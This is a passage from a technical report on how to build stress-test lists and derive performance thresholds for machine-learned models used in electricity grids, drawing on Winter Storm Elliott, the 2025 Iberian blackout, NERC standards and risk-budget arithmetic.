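That peak was not among PJM's ten highest daily winter peaks, and it almost matched the peak PJM had expected in a normal winter. A detector that only compared total demand with a tested range would not have flagged it. The peak resulted from a combination of bitter cold, one of the largest temperature drops on record, a holiday and a weekend. PJM's forecasting models had been trained on data from mid-2019 to mid-2022, which did not include that combination. Most of the eight operators used about three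 years of history.

Three years of data are unlikely to include a particular combination of this kind. Suppose a cold spell of this severity comes once in ten years and is equally likely to fall on any of 90 winter days. It will fall in a ten-day holiday period about once in 90 years, so three years of data have about a 3% chance of including such a severe cold spell during the holiday.

Most operators also wrongly expected demand to fall, as it usually does on holidays. PJM had changed its process in earlier years because its holiday forecasts tended to be too high. Severe cold raises demand, because homes with heat pumps switch to resistance heating and can use up to four times as much power at −10 °F as at 32 °F. Operators who reran their forecasts with the actual temperatures still got demand wrong, so a perfect weather forecast would not have been enough.

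FERC and NERC do not separate the 64 forecasts into statistical and machine-learned ones. Ten months after the storm, PJM (2023) listed "routine neural net training" and lookups of similar past days among its ways of reducing forecast error, but it's unclear which method produced the December forecasts. Some operators also adjusted their forecasts by hand. The errors therefore can't count as a failure of machine learning, although a neural network trained on the same three years would have had the same gap in its data. Two utilities, in Kentucky and South Carolina, added a margin for forecast error and had the smallest errors on 24 December.

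A monthly average can hide large errors on a few days. The energy consultant Alison Silverstein told S&P Global that "what matters is not the mean but the misses". Chen (2023), in *System Operations Report*, gives PJM's average error at the daily peak as 2.20% for December 2022, which is within the 3% target. Without the two storm days, it would have been roughly 1.9%.

The lockdowns of 2020 caused a different kind of error, because people's behaviour changed while the weather and the calendar stayed ordinary. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) forecast demand with generalised additive models, which add up separate effects such as temperature and time of day. The standard versions did poorly from the start of the lockdown, and versions that kept adjusting to the latest demand did much better.

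Machine-learned forecasters had the same problem if they relied on the same inputs. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) added data on people's movements to neural networks and reported a more than threefold improvement over conventional methods. The usual inputs did not show whether people were at work, and few forecasters had reason to include that information before 2020. However, a tester could have imagined a sudden fall in demand without foreseeing a pandemic.

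### A blackout that began with a known problem

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, calls it the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

Engineers had prepared for one part of the mechanism. Earlier that day, power had begun to oscillate between regions of the grid, and the French and Spanish operators damped the oscillations using a common protocol. But these measures also reduced the flow on transmission lines, and a lightly loaded line produces reactive power, which raises voltage. At that stage the voltage was still within its operating range.

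Several weaknesses then combined. Many renewable plants ran at a fixed ratio of reactive to active power and did not respond to voltage, and some conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. Operators manually switched the shunt reactors, which lower the voltage, and only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin before plants' protection systems disconnected them.

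The first 355 MW of generation tripped at 12:32:57, another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and tripped more plants. By 12:33:21, all the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Automatic defence plans cut off customers, as they should when generation falls short. But this also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage, and it could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage.

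The list therefore included oscillations but apparently not a cascade of overvoltage trips, even though engineers understood the parts of such a cascade. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes many interacting factors and says the technology to deal with them already exists.

Adding "high voltage in Spain" to a test list might not have been enough either. The panel found that many plants' protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. A simulator that assumed the required settings could have shown those plants staying connected. A security-assessment model trained and tested on that simulator would have made the same error.

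### A listed fault with an unlisted response

The same difficulty appeared in northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. According to NERC's incident review of January 2025, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line, and automatic attempts to put the line back into service produced six faults in 82 seconds. The protection cleared every fault correctly, but the voltage dipped each time, and data centres moved about 1,500 MW of demand to their own backup supplies. After three disturbances within a minute, some backup systems stay disconnected from the grid until someone switches them back by hand.

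A fault on one line is among the first events on any contingency list, but planners had not foreseen how the customers would respond. Operators keep reserves for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but they had little experience of losing so much demand at once, which makes frequency and voltage rise.

NERC later evaluated 33,282 MW of operating data-centre load to find out how widespread the problem was. It found that existing physical models of the grid could not predict how 25,504 MW of that load, or 77%, would behave in a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*. This matters for learned models because developers train and test them on simulations from those physical models.

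### How standards already define a rare event

NERC's planning standards show that a committee can define a rare event precisely. TPL-007 covers geomagnetic storms, in which activity on the sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field and drives slowly varying currents through long transmission lines. These currents can overheat transformers and depress the voltage. Planners must study a benchmark storm with a peak electric field of

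E = 8 · α · β volts per kilometre.

The factor α reduces the field at lower geomagnetic latitudes, and β adjusts it for how well the local ground conducts. For a geomagnetic latitude of L degrees, α = 0.001 · e^(0.115L), restricted to between 0.1 and 1. α is about 1 at 60 degrees and about 0.31 at 50 degrees. A utility at 50 degrees with β = 0.8 would therefore study a peak field of about 2 volts per kilometre.

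The benchmark is meant to represent a storm that occurs about once in 100 years. NERC extrapolated it from roughly two decades of magnetic measurements in northern Europe. The shape of the storm over time comes from a recording of the March 1989 storm, which blacked out Quebec. The 8 volts per kilometre is an average over a wide area, so a supplemental event uses 12 to represent stronger local peaks. If the benchmark storm would drive 75 amperes or more per phase through a transformer, its owner has to assess how hot the transformer would get.

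TPL-008, which FERC approved in 2025, does something similar for heat and cold. Planners in each zone choose one common event of each kind under these rules:

1. They use at least 40 years of temperature data, ending no more than five years before they make the choice.
2. They average the daily maximum temperature (for heat) or the daily minimum (for cold) across the zone over three consecutive days.
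3. They choose one of the 20 most extreme results.

They then model the grid at those temperatures, study contingencies on it, and vary assumptions such as load or generation. They must repeat the assessment at least every five years.

The third rule is less strict than it seems. If the 20 results came from separate cold spells, a spell like the mildest would occur about every two years. It is probably somewhat rarer, because several of the results may come from the same spell. A three-day average also ignores how quickly the temperature changes. Daily minimums of 40, 7 and 4 °F have the same average as three days at 17 °F, but the first sequence includes a sudden drop like the one during Elliott, when Chattanooga went from 49 to 7 °F.

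### What a benchmark for learned models would contain

These standards test the grid. A transformer heats up in the same way whether or not its owner has read TPL-007, whereas a developer can train a model on a published benchmark storm until it passes. A benchmark for AI models could therefore publish its selection rule but would have to withhold the test cases. It would need at least the following:

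1. **A severity rule.** It should state the length of record, the quantity to rank and the severity required, so that a developer can't choose the mildest eligible event.
2. **The whole sequence.** A forecaster needs the days before the storm, and a relay needs the waveform before and after the fault.
3. **The inputs as they arrived at the time.** These include wrong weather forecasts and out-of-date plant data. During Elliott, PJM had little or no notice in 92% of the cases where a generator failed to perform, so a model would have counted many of those plants as available.
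4. **Local scaling.** Just as α and β adapt one storm to many places, the benchmark should adapt its event to each grid's heating, generation and large customers.
5. **Several variants.** A laboratory could move the same cold spell to a holiday, speed up the temperature drop or take a second line out of service.
6. **A check on the right answers.** The simulator should first reproduce measurements from real disturbances.

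TPL-008 could already supply the starting point for testing models that assess security. A planner has to build the grid model for the extreme cold event anyway, and a tester could run thousands of contingencies on it and compare the learned model's results with the simulator's. The same grid model would be much less useful for testing a demand forecaster, because the planner has assumed the demand that the forecaster should predict.

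### Five ways to extend the list

**Historical replay** feeds a model the data from a past emergency. It preserves details that nobody would think to invent, such as a holiday in the middle of a cold spell. As with relay episodes, developers must keep the entire event out of the training data. Replay can't include events that haven't happened yet. It also goes out of date, because the weather of 2014 would produce different demand on a grid that has since gained heat pumps and data centres. The record contains only what followed from the operators' actions, so testing a control agent also requires a simulator to work out what would have followed from the agent's actions.

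**Stressed simulation** raises loads or removes equipment until the simulated grid is close to its limits. Testers can generate any number of cases this way, but the cases depend on how they apply the stress. Before the winter of 2022, planners in the southeastern United States studied cold weather by raising demand in one subregion at a time, according to FERC and NERC. They also simulated sending 12,000 MW from PJM to the southern part of a neighbouring grid. These studies found no transmission problem that operators couldn't manage. During Winter Storm Elliott, neighbouring areas reached their peaks and lost generators within hours of one another, so few had power to send. Each simulation may have been accurate, but none represented a shortage in all these areas at once.

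Generated weather could have helped with that. Climate models, statistical generators and machine-learned generators can produce thousands of plausible winters, including cold spells that cover a larger area than any on record. A good generator keeps temperature, wind and cloud consistent across a continent. However, a generator fitted to past weather may underestimate how often extremes coincide. Someone also still has to estimate the resulting demand and equipment failures, and the reruns after Elliott showed that these estimates can be badly wrong even when the temperatures are right.

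**Adversarial search** uses an optimiser to look for the inputs on which a particular model does worst, as verification does within a certified region. The search may find combinations of conditions that no expert would suggest, which is useful because even 20 conditions yield 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. But the optimiser can change only the quantities that the tester gives it. If the grid model has no variable for how many voltage dips a backup system tolerates, the search cannot find the Virginia event.

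**Expert elicitation** asks people what could go wrong, which makes it the best of the five for finding missing variables. An engineer who installs backup supplies could have quickly described the counter in the Virginia data centres. But testers would have had to ask that engineer, and grid operators normally consult one another. Experts tend to give too much weight to recent events, as PJM's earlier correction for holiday forecasts suggests. Asking people separately before they meet reduces the influence of the most confident speaker, but it won't add knowledge the group lacks.

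Given these weaknesses, it makes sense for experts to suggest mechanisms and variables first, and for engineers then to add them to the simulator and check it against replayed events. Generating weather or searching for the worst case is worthwhile only after that, because a search through a simulator that leaves out the important behaviour can use a lot of computing time and still produce a misleading result.

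### When the models change the grid

Even a complete list of dangerous events would describe the grid as it was before operators started using the models. In a working paper, RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations of a power grid, gradually increasing the number of operators with AI. The grid performed well at first, but its performance began to decline once a critical mass of operators had AI. The operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and the others struggled to understand those actions and respond.

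The distribution of grid states can depend on how many operators use such models. A test before deployment samples the grid when no operators use them, and a pilot at one company samples it when one does. Regulators need to know what happens at the number the industry eventually reaches, and RAND's result suggests that a successful pilot may be a poor guide to that, even if no single model becomes less accurate. The critical mass on a real grid could be quite different from the simulated one, or there might be none if operators shared their plans.

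Widespread use could also make errors coincide. Suppose ten neighbouring utilities each have 10,000 MW of demand and a typical forecast error of 800 MW. If their errors are independent, the typical error for the whole area is about 2,500 MW. If all ten buy the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the error is 8,000 MW, and all ten look for imports at the same time. The Elliott forecasts came from eight organisations and still nearly all erred in the same direction, so using different suppliers would only partly solve the problem.

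Customers' AI systems will change demand too. RAND also modelled a bitterly cold week in Europe and found that software which adjusts heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. A forecasting model trained before such software became common would apply the old relation between cold and demand, and the correct answers in its cold-weather tests would need updating.

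Testers can study these effects by running several copies of a model alongside conventional operators in one simulated grid and gradually increasing the number of copies, k. RAND recommends regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out AI applications before using them on the grid, and mandatory reporting of any AI use in the electric system. Reporting would let regulators compare the k in actual use with the largest k tested.

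### What belongs on a list, and when to revise it

Testers can list extreme temperatures, geomagnetic storms and the loss of known equipment in advance, because each has either a physical description or a long record. FERC's *January 2025 Arctic Events* lists cold-weather events that challenged the American grid in 2014, 2021, 2022 and 2024, so severe cold is foreseeable. Testers should also include combinations of weather and calendar dates, such as a record cold spell on a holiday weekend. That combination is easy to anticipate, and testing it would have exposed the gap in PJM's training data.

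Events like the lockdowns, the Iberian cascade and the Virginia load loss are much harder to name beforehand, but testers can specify the effect without the cause. For example, they could cut demand by 15% for a month, remove 1,500 MW of load in a second, or raise the voltage across a region until plants start to trip. The size of each shock is a matter of judgement, and the largest on record plus a margin is a reasonable starting point. Such a test shows whether a model fails, or hands over to its fallback, under a given shock, but not how many failures to expect each year.

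Neither approach covers behaviour that is missing from the simulator. For that, operators depend on measurements from real disturbances, information from the owners of new equipment, and a fallback that doesn't share the model's assumptions.

The five-year cycle in TPL-008 is reasonable for temperature but too slow for a grid where data centres are multiplying. The response to the Virginia event shows how long revision can take. NERC published its review six months after the event, then issued a first alert in September 2025 and a highest-level alert in 2026. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (Patel, 2026) reports that in July 2026, two years after the event, FERC directed NERC to file mandatory standards for such loads. A test list for AI models could change faster, because adding a case requires no new equipment.

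A standard should require a revision of the list of dangerous events after any disturbance, including near misses and events in other countries, whose cause or effect is not on the list. It should also require one when the amount of a new type of equipment, or the number of operators using similar models, passes a level fixed in advance. Frequent warnings from a model's detector are another good reason to revise the list.

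Testers should keep the old cases when they add new ones. After Winter Storm Elliott, PJM adjusted its short-term forecasting to better capture extreme weather. If it tested the new version only on cold holidays, it could bring back the excessive forecasts for mild holidays that it had corrected earlier. Testers should also run the new cases on models already in use, because those models were approved only for the cases on the list at the time.

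## What a performance threshold should be derived from

Even a complete list of dangerous events doesn't determine how often a model may fail on them. The EU's AI Act will require providers to set thresholds in advance, but it lets them choose how to derive those thresholds. A threshold could be based on the cost of errors, the record of the tool the model replaces, the risk society accepts from the grid as a whole, or the scores of current models. These can give very different thresholds for the same model.

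### The cost of errors

Suppose a security-assessment model outputs a probability p that the present state is dangerous. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed one, each compared with the right decision. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)·C_F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p·C_M. An alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

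If a false alarm costs $10,000 in rearranged generation and a missed alarm costs $9.99 million, or 999 times as much, the cut-off is 0.001. A cut-off of 0.5 would be right only if both errors cost the same. The 0.001 cut-off applies to the probability for a single state, unlike the similar figure for the false-trip budget in the relay tests, which limited an error rate over many windows.

C_M is hard to estimate because a dangerous state does harm only if the contingency happens before the state ends. Suppose that in such a state the failure of one line would cause a $10 billion blackout, and that the line fails once a year on average. The chance that it fails in a given 15 minutes is about 1 in 35,000, so C_M is about $285,000 and the cut-off is 0.034. If the line fails once in ten years, the cut-off rises to 0.26. Operators who follow the N-1 criterion protect against the line's failure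 however unlikely it is, so in effect they set C_M much higher. A utility may also underestimate C_M if it counts only its own losses, because its customers bear most of the harm from a blackout.

Costs can also give a threshold for the model's performance. If a share π of states is dangerous, and the model has a missed-alarm rate M and a false-alarm rate F, its expected cost per state is

K = π·M·C_M + (1 − π)·F·C_F.

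Suppose a missed alarm costs 999 times as much as a false alarm (C_F = 1, C_M = 999) and one state in 1,000 is dangerous. A percentage point of missed alarms then adds as much to the cost as a percentage point of false alarms. If model A misses 1% of dangerous states and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones, its cost is equivalent to 0.030 false alarms per state. If model B misses 2% and wrongly flags 0.5%, its cost is 0.025, which is lower than A's although B misses twice as many dangerous states. A regulator could require K to be no higher than the cost of the present procedure.

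But in a storm that makes half of all states dangerous, A costs about 5 per state and B about 10. A threshold on K therefore has to specify the conditions as well as the costs.

### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule for raising alarms works only if the model's probabilities are calibrated. For example, of the states it gives a 0.1% probability of danger, one in 1,000 must be dangerous. A model calibrated on familiar data may not be calibrated in a storm. Suppose a storm makes dangerous states more common but doesn't change how dangerous states or safe states look in the model's inputs. If the share of dangerous states rises from one in 1,000 to one half, the odds of danger rise 999-fold. A state that the model gives a probability of 0.05%, half the cut-off, is then dangerous about one time in three, but the model raises no alarm.

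An operator who knew the new share of dangerous states could correct for this by rescaling the model's probabilities. But if a new type of inverter changes which states are dangerous, the old probabilities may not be a useful guide to them, and rescaling will not help. Checking calibration at such low probabilities also takes a lot of data. By the zero-failure bound, showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 states below the cut-off are dangerous takes about 3,000 independent cases from the new conditions, none of them dangerous.

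The economists Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, offer a way to choose without trusting the model's probabilities. They derive a cut-off of the same form for a doctor who must decide between watching a patient and treating aggressively. But they evaluate a prediction method over every population that might have produced the training data and every population to which the predictions might apply. For each possibility s, they calculate the regret of a choice c:

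regret(c, s) = L(c, s) − min_d L(d, s).

Here L(c, s) is the expected loss, and the second term is the loss from the best available choice if s were known. They favour the choice with the smallest maximum regret, because its loss is close to that of the best choice in every population on the list.

In the example above, the choices are models A and B, and the possibilities are ordinary days and storms. On ordinary days A costs 0.005 more than B, and in storms B costs about 5 more than A. The maximum regret is 0.005 for A and about 5 for B, so a utility would choose A without estimating how often storms occur. Storms are expensive with either model, but regret includes only the cost that a better choice would have avoided.

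The method also gives guidance when data from the relevant conditions are scarce. As an illustration, Dominitz and Manski estimate the probability of severe liver disease in women from the records of both women and men, assuming that the probabilities for the two sexes differ by at most 0.1. With records for 5 women and 15 men, the maximum regret is 0.065 if the doctor uses only the women's records and 0.051 if all records count equally. The best weighting gives each woman's record more weight than each man's and reduces the maximum regret to 0.034. An electric utility with five storm records and many more from ordinary days has a similar problem, and would have to state how much the two kinds of day could differ, which an ordinary held-out test does not require.

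Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that the calculations are often demanding and that hardly anyone uses minimax regret in practice. Their examples are small and medical, so developing a version for a large neural network on a real grid would be a research project. The answer also depends on which populations are listed, so it would not account for a cascade that nobody listed. Even so, a limit on maximum regret would be a meaningful threshold. A regulator could require that, in every listed condition, a model cost at most a stated amount more than the best available tool.

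### The tool that the model replaces

A standard could instead require a learned model to perform about as well as the tool it replaces. Nobody would then have to estimate the cost of a blackout, and the utility probably has records of the old tool's errors.

For relays, the records count misoperations. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) lists failures to trip, slow trips and needless trips among these. ReliabilityFirst oversees grid reliability in part of the eastern United States. The misoperation rate is the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) gives continent-wide figures. Later figures from two regional bodies are in MRO's *2026 Regional Summer Assessment* (2026) and WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025*.

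| Area | Period | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All NERC regions | 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |
| Texas | 2024 | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% |
| Northeast (NPCC) | 2024 | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| Midwest and central Canada (MRO) | 2025 | 3,127 | 198 | 6.3% |
| West (WECC) | Last quarter of 2025 | 1,223 | 53 | 4.3% |

To compare a new tool with an old one, medical researchers use a non-inferiority test. Before the trial, they fix a margin δ, the largest loss of performance they would accept in return for other benefits, such as speed or lower cost. The new tool passes if

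upper 95% limit on (r_new − r_old) < δ,

where r_new and r_old are the two failure rates. Finding no significant difference between the tools would be much weaker evidence. In ReliabilityFirst's region, the misoperation rate was 7.3% in 2024 and 8.6% over the previous four years, but NERC found no statistically significant trend there. A learned relay that was a percentage point worse might likewise escape notice.

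The margin largely determines the size of the trial. If both kinds of relay misoperate 5.6% of the time and the margin is one percentage point, a trial needs roughly 2,900 operations of each kind. The combined total is almost two years of operations in MRO's region. A margin of 0.1 points would require 100 times as many, or about 30 years of operations across all NERC regions. Replaying recorded faults through both relays would usually require fewer cases, because only the faults on which the relays behave differently affect the comparison.

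### What the baselines leave out

The 5.6% includes failures that don't come from a relay's decision rule. ReliabilityFirst attributes 39% of misoperations in its region to human performance, such as wrong settings, design errors or test switches that a crew left open. Faulty wiring would affect a learned relay too, so a model that missed 3% of faults in a simulator would not necessarily improve on the 5.6%. The official definition of a misoperation also treats all of an element's protection as a whole, so a relay's failure may not count if its backup works correctly.

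The rate can also change while the relays stay the same. Some misoperations happen without a fault, so the rate can rise in a year with fewer faults. NERC partly attributes the high rate in the northeast to this, because such misoperations have historically made up about half of the total there. A comparison should therefore measure failures per fault separately from needless trips per relay per year.

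Averages across voltage levels are misleading too. In ReliabilityFirst's region, the yearly misoperation rate between 2020 and 2024 ranged from 4.4% to 9.7% on 138 kV equipment, but from about 12% to about 30% at 500 and 765 kV. ReliabilityFirst is not very concerned about the high rates because the numbers involved are small. But a learned relay that misoperated 10% of the time would do worse than the recorded rates at 138 kV and better than those at 500 and 765 kV.

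Misoperations also vary in severity. NERC scores each misoperation from about 0.30 to 1 according to its voltage, equipment, cause and type. One misoperation in 2024 scored 0.94 because the protection failed to trip a generator during a fault, which could have damaged the generator. A non-inferiority test could compare total severity scores as well as the number of misoperations.

Matching the old tool may also preserve a poor level of safety. In 2024, misoperations contributed to 34 of the 60 transmission events that NERC analysed. If a standard lets each new model fail one percentage point more often than the one it replaces, ten replacements could add ten points to the failure rate. The standard can prevent this by comparing every new model with the original tool.

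Demand forecasts need at least two baselines, such as the usual target of about 3% error and the average error of 11.25% on the worse day of Winter Storm Elliott. A learned forecaster that met the 3% target but had an error above 11.25% on a day like that would be less accurate than existing forecasts when accuracy matters most.

Forecasts made months ahead can also be too low more often than intended. According to MRO, demand should have a 50% chance of exceeding a normal (50/50) forecast and a 10% chance of exceeding an extreme (90/10) forecast. In NERC's figures for summer 2024, demand exceeded the normal forecast in 16 of 20 areas and the extreme forecast in four, including Texas, where the peak was 85,500 MW and the extreme forecast was 82,300 MW. If the forecasts had matched their stated probabilities, demand would have exceeded the normal forecast in about ten areas and the extreme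 forecast in about two. One summer doesn't prove a bias, because neighbouring areas share weather and some define an extreme peak differently. But a test that compared only average errors, which were about 5% of the actual peak, would not detect a model that repeated the same underestimates.

### Equal averages and simultaneous failures

Even a fair comparison of average failure rates can miss the risk of many relays failing at once. Suppose a storm causes faults at 100 sites, and each site's relay has a 5.6% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, five or six relays fail on average, and rarely more than 12. Now suppose the relays are 100 copies of one learned relay, with a shared flaw that 5.6% of storms trigger and no other failures. The average number of failures is the same, but all 100 relays fail together in about one storm in 18.

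Backup protection can usually contain a few scattered failures, but 100 at once could cause a widespread blackout. Matching the average performance of conventional relays is therefore not enough if many sites use the same learned model. Conventional relays can share flaws too, such as a wrong setting that engineers copy from site to site, but utilities own relays of many makes and ages. A standard for learned relays would need a separate limit on simultaneous failures, which testers could measure by running every copy through the same simulated storm. The standard could also cap the share of a region's relays that use one model, or require a conventional relay as backup.

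### Working down from the risk to the grid

Power planners already use a target for the whole system. Under the one-day-in-ten-years criterion, they plan enough generation that demand should exceed supply on no more than one day in ten years on average. Written as a sum over the days of a year, this means

Σ_d P(supply_d < demand_d) ≤ 0.1.

NERC uses this criterion, together with limits on lost load, to decide which parts of North America face a high risk of shortage (Moura and Hegerle, 2026, *Long-Term Reliability Assessment*). The criterion alone does not limit how long a shortage lasts or how many customers it affects.

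A forecasting model could receive a share of this allowance. If a utility set aside a tenth of it for shortages caused by day-ahead forecasts, such a shortage could happen once in 100 years. At one forecast a day, no more than about one forecast in 36,500 could be too low by more than the reserves could cover. The average error would hardly matter for this purpose. The criterion is less useful for relays and security assessment, because a grid with plenty of power plants can still collapse after a wrong trip or a missed alarm.

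Similarly, safety engineers in other industries first set a tolerable risk for the whole system and then try to allocate it among the parts, according to the National Academies. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public need to discuss what level of risk is tolerable. A level that is too high endangers people, while one that is too low can block useful technology.

IEC 61508 expresses the result as a safety integrity level (SIL). Each level has one band for functions that act no more than once a year and another for those that act more often or continuously:

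| Level | Probability of dangerous failure each time the function is needed | Dangerous failures per hour, frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10^−2 to 10^−1 | 10^−6 to 10^−5 |
| SIL 2 | 10^−3 to 10^−2 | 10^−7 to 10^−6 |
| SIL 3 | 10^−4 to 10^−3 | 10^−8 to 10^−7 |
| SIL 4 | 10^−5 to 10^−4 | 10^−9 to 10^−8 |

Suppose that once every two years a line has a fault that could start a fire, and society tolerates one such fire in 500 years. The relay may then fail to trip on at most 0.4% of these faults, which falls within SIL 2. The SIL bands cover failures to act when needed, so a SIL would cover a relay's dependability but not its security, which is its ability to avoid needless trips. A needless trip normally counts as a safe failure because it shuts the equipment down, but on a grid it can help to start a blackout.

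It is difficult to show that a learned model meets any of these levels. Engineers can calculate how often hardware will fail from the failure rates of its components, but software fails because of mistakes in its design. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes software development methods that get stricter at each level, such as tracing each requirement to the code that carries it out. A developer can't trace a requirement to particular weights in a neural network. Testing is a poor substitute, because showing with 95% confidence that a model meets even the lowest level for continuous use would take about 34 years of operation without a dangerous failure.

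Standards bodies are working on this problem. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. On a grid, these could be a learned relay, a fixed rule that blocks an agent's dangerous switching actions, and software that proposes relay settings. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

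Its successor, the TS 22440 series, keeps the same scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. ISO/IEC has assigned the requirements to part 1 and examples to part 3, which was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project listing. Until the requirements are final, the second arrangement is the easiest to justify under IEC 61508, because engineers can claim a SIL for the conventional safeguard and don't need one for the model.

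### An illustrative risk budget

The same top-down reasoning can give a missed-alarm limit for security assessment. Suppose a grid enters N dangerous states a year, other safeguards catch a share s of the alarms that the model misses, and the regulator tolerates T uncaught misses a year. The permitted miss rate m then follows from

N · m · (1 − s) ≤ T.

Suppose a power system enters 20 dangerous states a year, safeguards catch 90% of the model's misses, and one uncaught miss is tolerated per 100 years. The highest acceptable miss rate, m, is then 0.01/(20 × 0.1), or 0.5%. Showing with 95% confidence that the model's miss rate is below 0.5% takes 598 independent dangerous scenarios without a miss.

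The result depends heavily on the safeguards:

| Share of misses that other safeguards catch | Permitted miss rate | Dangerous scenarios without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 5,990 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 80% | 0.25% | 1,197 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 598 |
| 95% | 1% | 299 |
| 99% | 5% | 59 |

A developer who persuaded a regulator to assume that 99% of the model's misses are caught, instead of 90%, would get a limit ten times as lenient without improving the model. If the regulator assumes 90% and the true figure is 80%, a model at the limit will produce an uncaught miss every 50 years instead of every 100.

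The safeguard figure therefore needs its own evidence. To show with 95% confidence that safeguards catch at least 90% of misses, testers need 29 misses, and the safeguards must catch all of them. A model that misses 0.5% of dangerous states would produce 29 misses in about 5,800 scenarios, nearly ten times as many as the test of the model itself requires. Testers can avoid running that many scenarios by planting errors in the model's output, as in the proposed trials on training simulators. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, because an operator who catches 90% of random errors may catch far fewer in an ice storm that leads both the model and the operator to make mistakes.

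The tolerance also needs to specify whether it applies to one utility or the whole country, and whether it counts uncaught misses or blackouts. If 50 utilities each have one uncaught miss per 100 years, the country has one every two years. An uncaught miss leads to a blackout only if the critical line fails during the dangerous state. If each dangerous state lasts an hour and the line fails once a year at random, the two would coincide only about once in 440 years, even if the model missed every dangerous state. A regulator who counted blackouts on that assumption could conclude that the grid didn't need the model. But lines fail most often in the storms that also create dangerous states, so it is unsafe to assume that failures are random. Counting uncaught misses avoids that assumption and is closer to the N-1 criterion.

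This budget puts no limit on false alarms, so a model that raised an alarm in every state would meet it. A standard would also need a limit based on the cost of false alarms or on how many an operator can investigate in a shift.

### What current models achieve

The easiest threshold to set is the score of the best current models, or slightly below it. A committee needs only a benchmark to set it, and knows that at least one product can pass. The threshold can keep clearly inferior products off the market, and the committee can tighten it as models improve.

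But the best model's score has no connection to harm. If the best model missed 2% of dangerous states, a threshold copied from it would allow an uncaught miss every 25 years, four times the rate tolerated in the risk budget. If the best model missed 0.05%, the same approach would reject a model that missed 0.3%, even though that is within the budget. The approach is weakest in difficult conditions, where even the best models perform badly. In the *PFΔ* tests close to voltage collapse, the best version of CANOS-PF had an average mismatch of about 37 MVA per bus, and a tool could meet a threshold set at that level and still be of little use to operators.

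Dominitz and Manski also argue that competitions on a common test set cannot yield generalisable lessons about prediction. Suppliers on a standards committee have an interest in a threshold their products already meet. Current scores are more useful for checking whether a threshold is feasible than for setting it. If no model meets the limit derived from a risk budget, a utility can add safeguards, narrow the operating range or keep the conventional tool, but the shortfall is not a reason to relax the limit.

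### Thresholds for the five uses

No single source suits every use. For relays, it is practical to base the threshold on the existing tool's performance, because years of misoperation records are available. This doesn't work for power flow surrogates, because a conventional solver is almost exact when it converges, so any surrogate would be less accurate. Their error threshold should come from the margin that operators keep below line and voltage limits. Security assessment and language-model agents need a risk budget, because their rare errors can do great harm and how much of it reaches the grid depends on the other safeguards.

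Who sets the threshold should depend on who bears the harm. A utility can weigh its own costs, but a regulator is better placed to decide how much risk customers should accept.

| Use | Suitable measure | Kind of threshold | Who could set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | How often errors exceed reserves, and average error, both in ordinary and extreme weather | A share of the adequacy criterion for large errors; non-inferiority for the average | The grid operator, with the regulator's approval |
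| Power flow surrogates | Largest error in flows and voltages, and the share of overloads missed | An engineering tolerance smaller than the operating margin, with a solver check | The operator or planner who relies on the results |
| Security assessment | Missed alarms per dangerous state, for each kind of event, and false alarms per day | A risk budget for missed alarms; a cost limit for false ones | The regulator for the tolerable risk; the operator for the cost limit |
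| Fault protection | Failures per fault, needless trips per relay each year, and joint failures | Non-inferiority at each voltage level, plus a cap on joint failures | A standards body for the type test; the utility for stricter local limits |
| Language-model agents | Harmful advice that passes all checks, and dangerous contingencies left out | A risk budget for the agent, its checks and the operator together | The utility, within limits from the regulator on what the agent may do |
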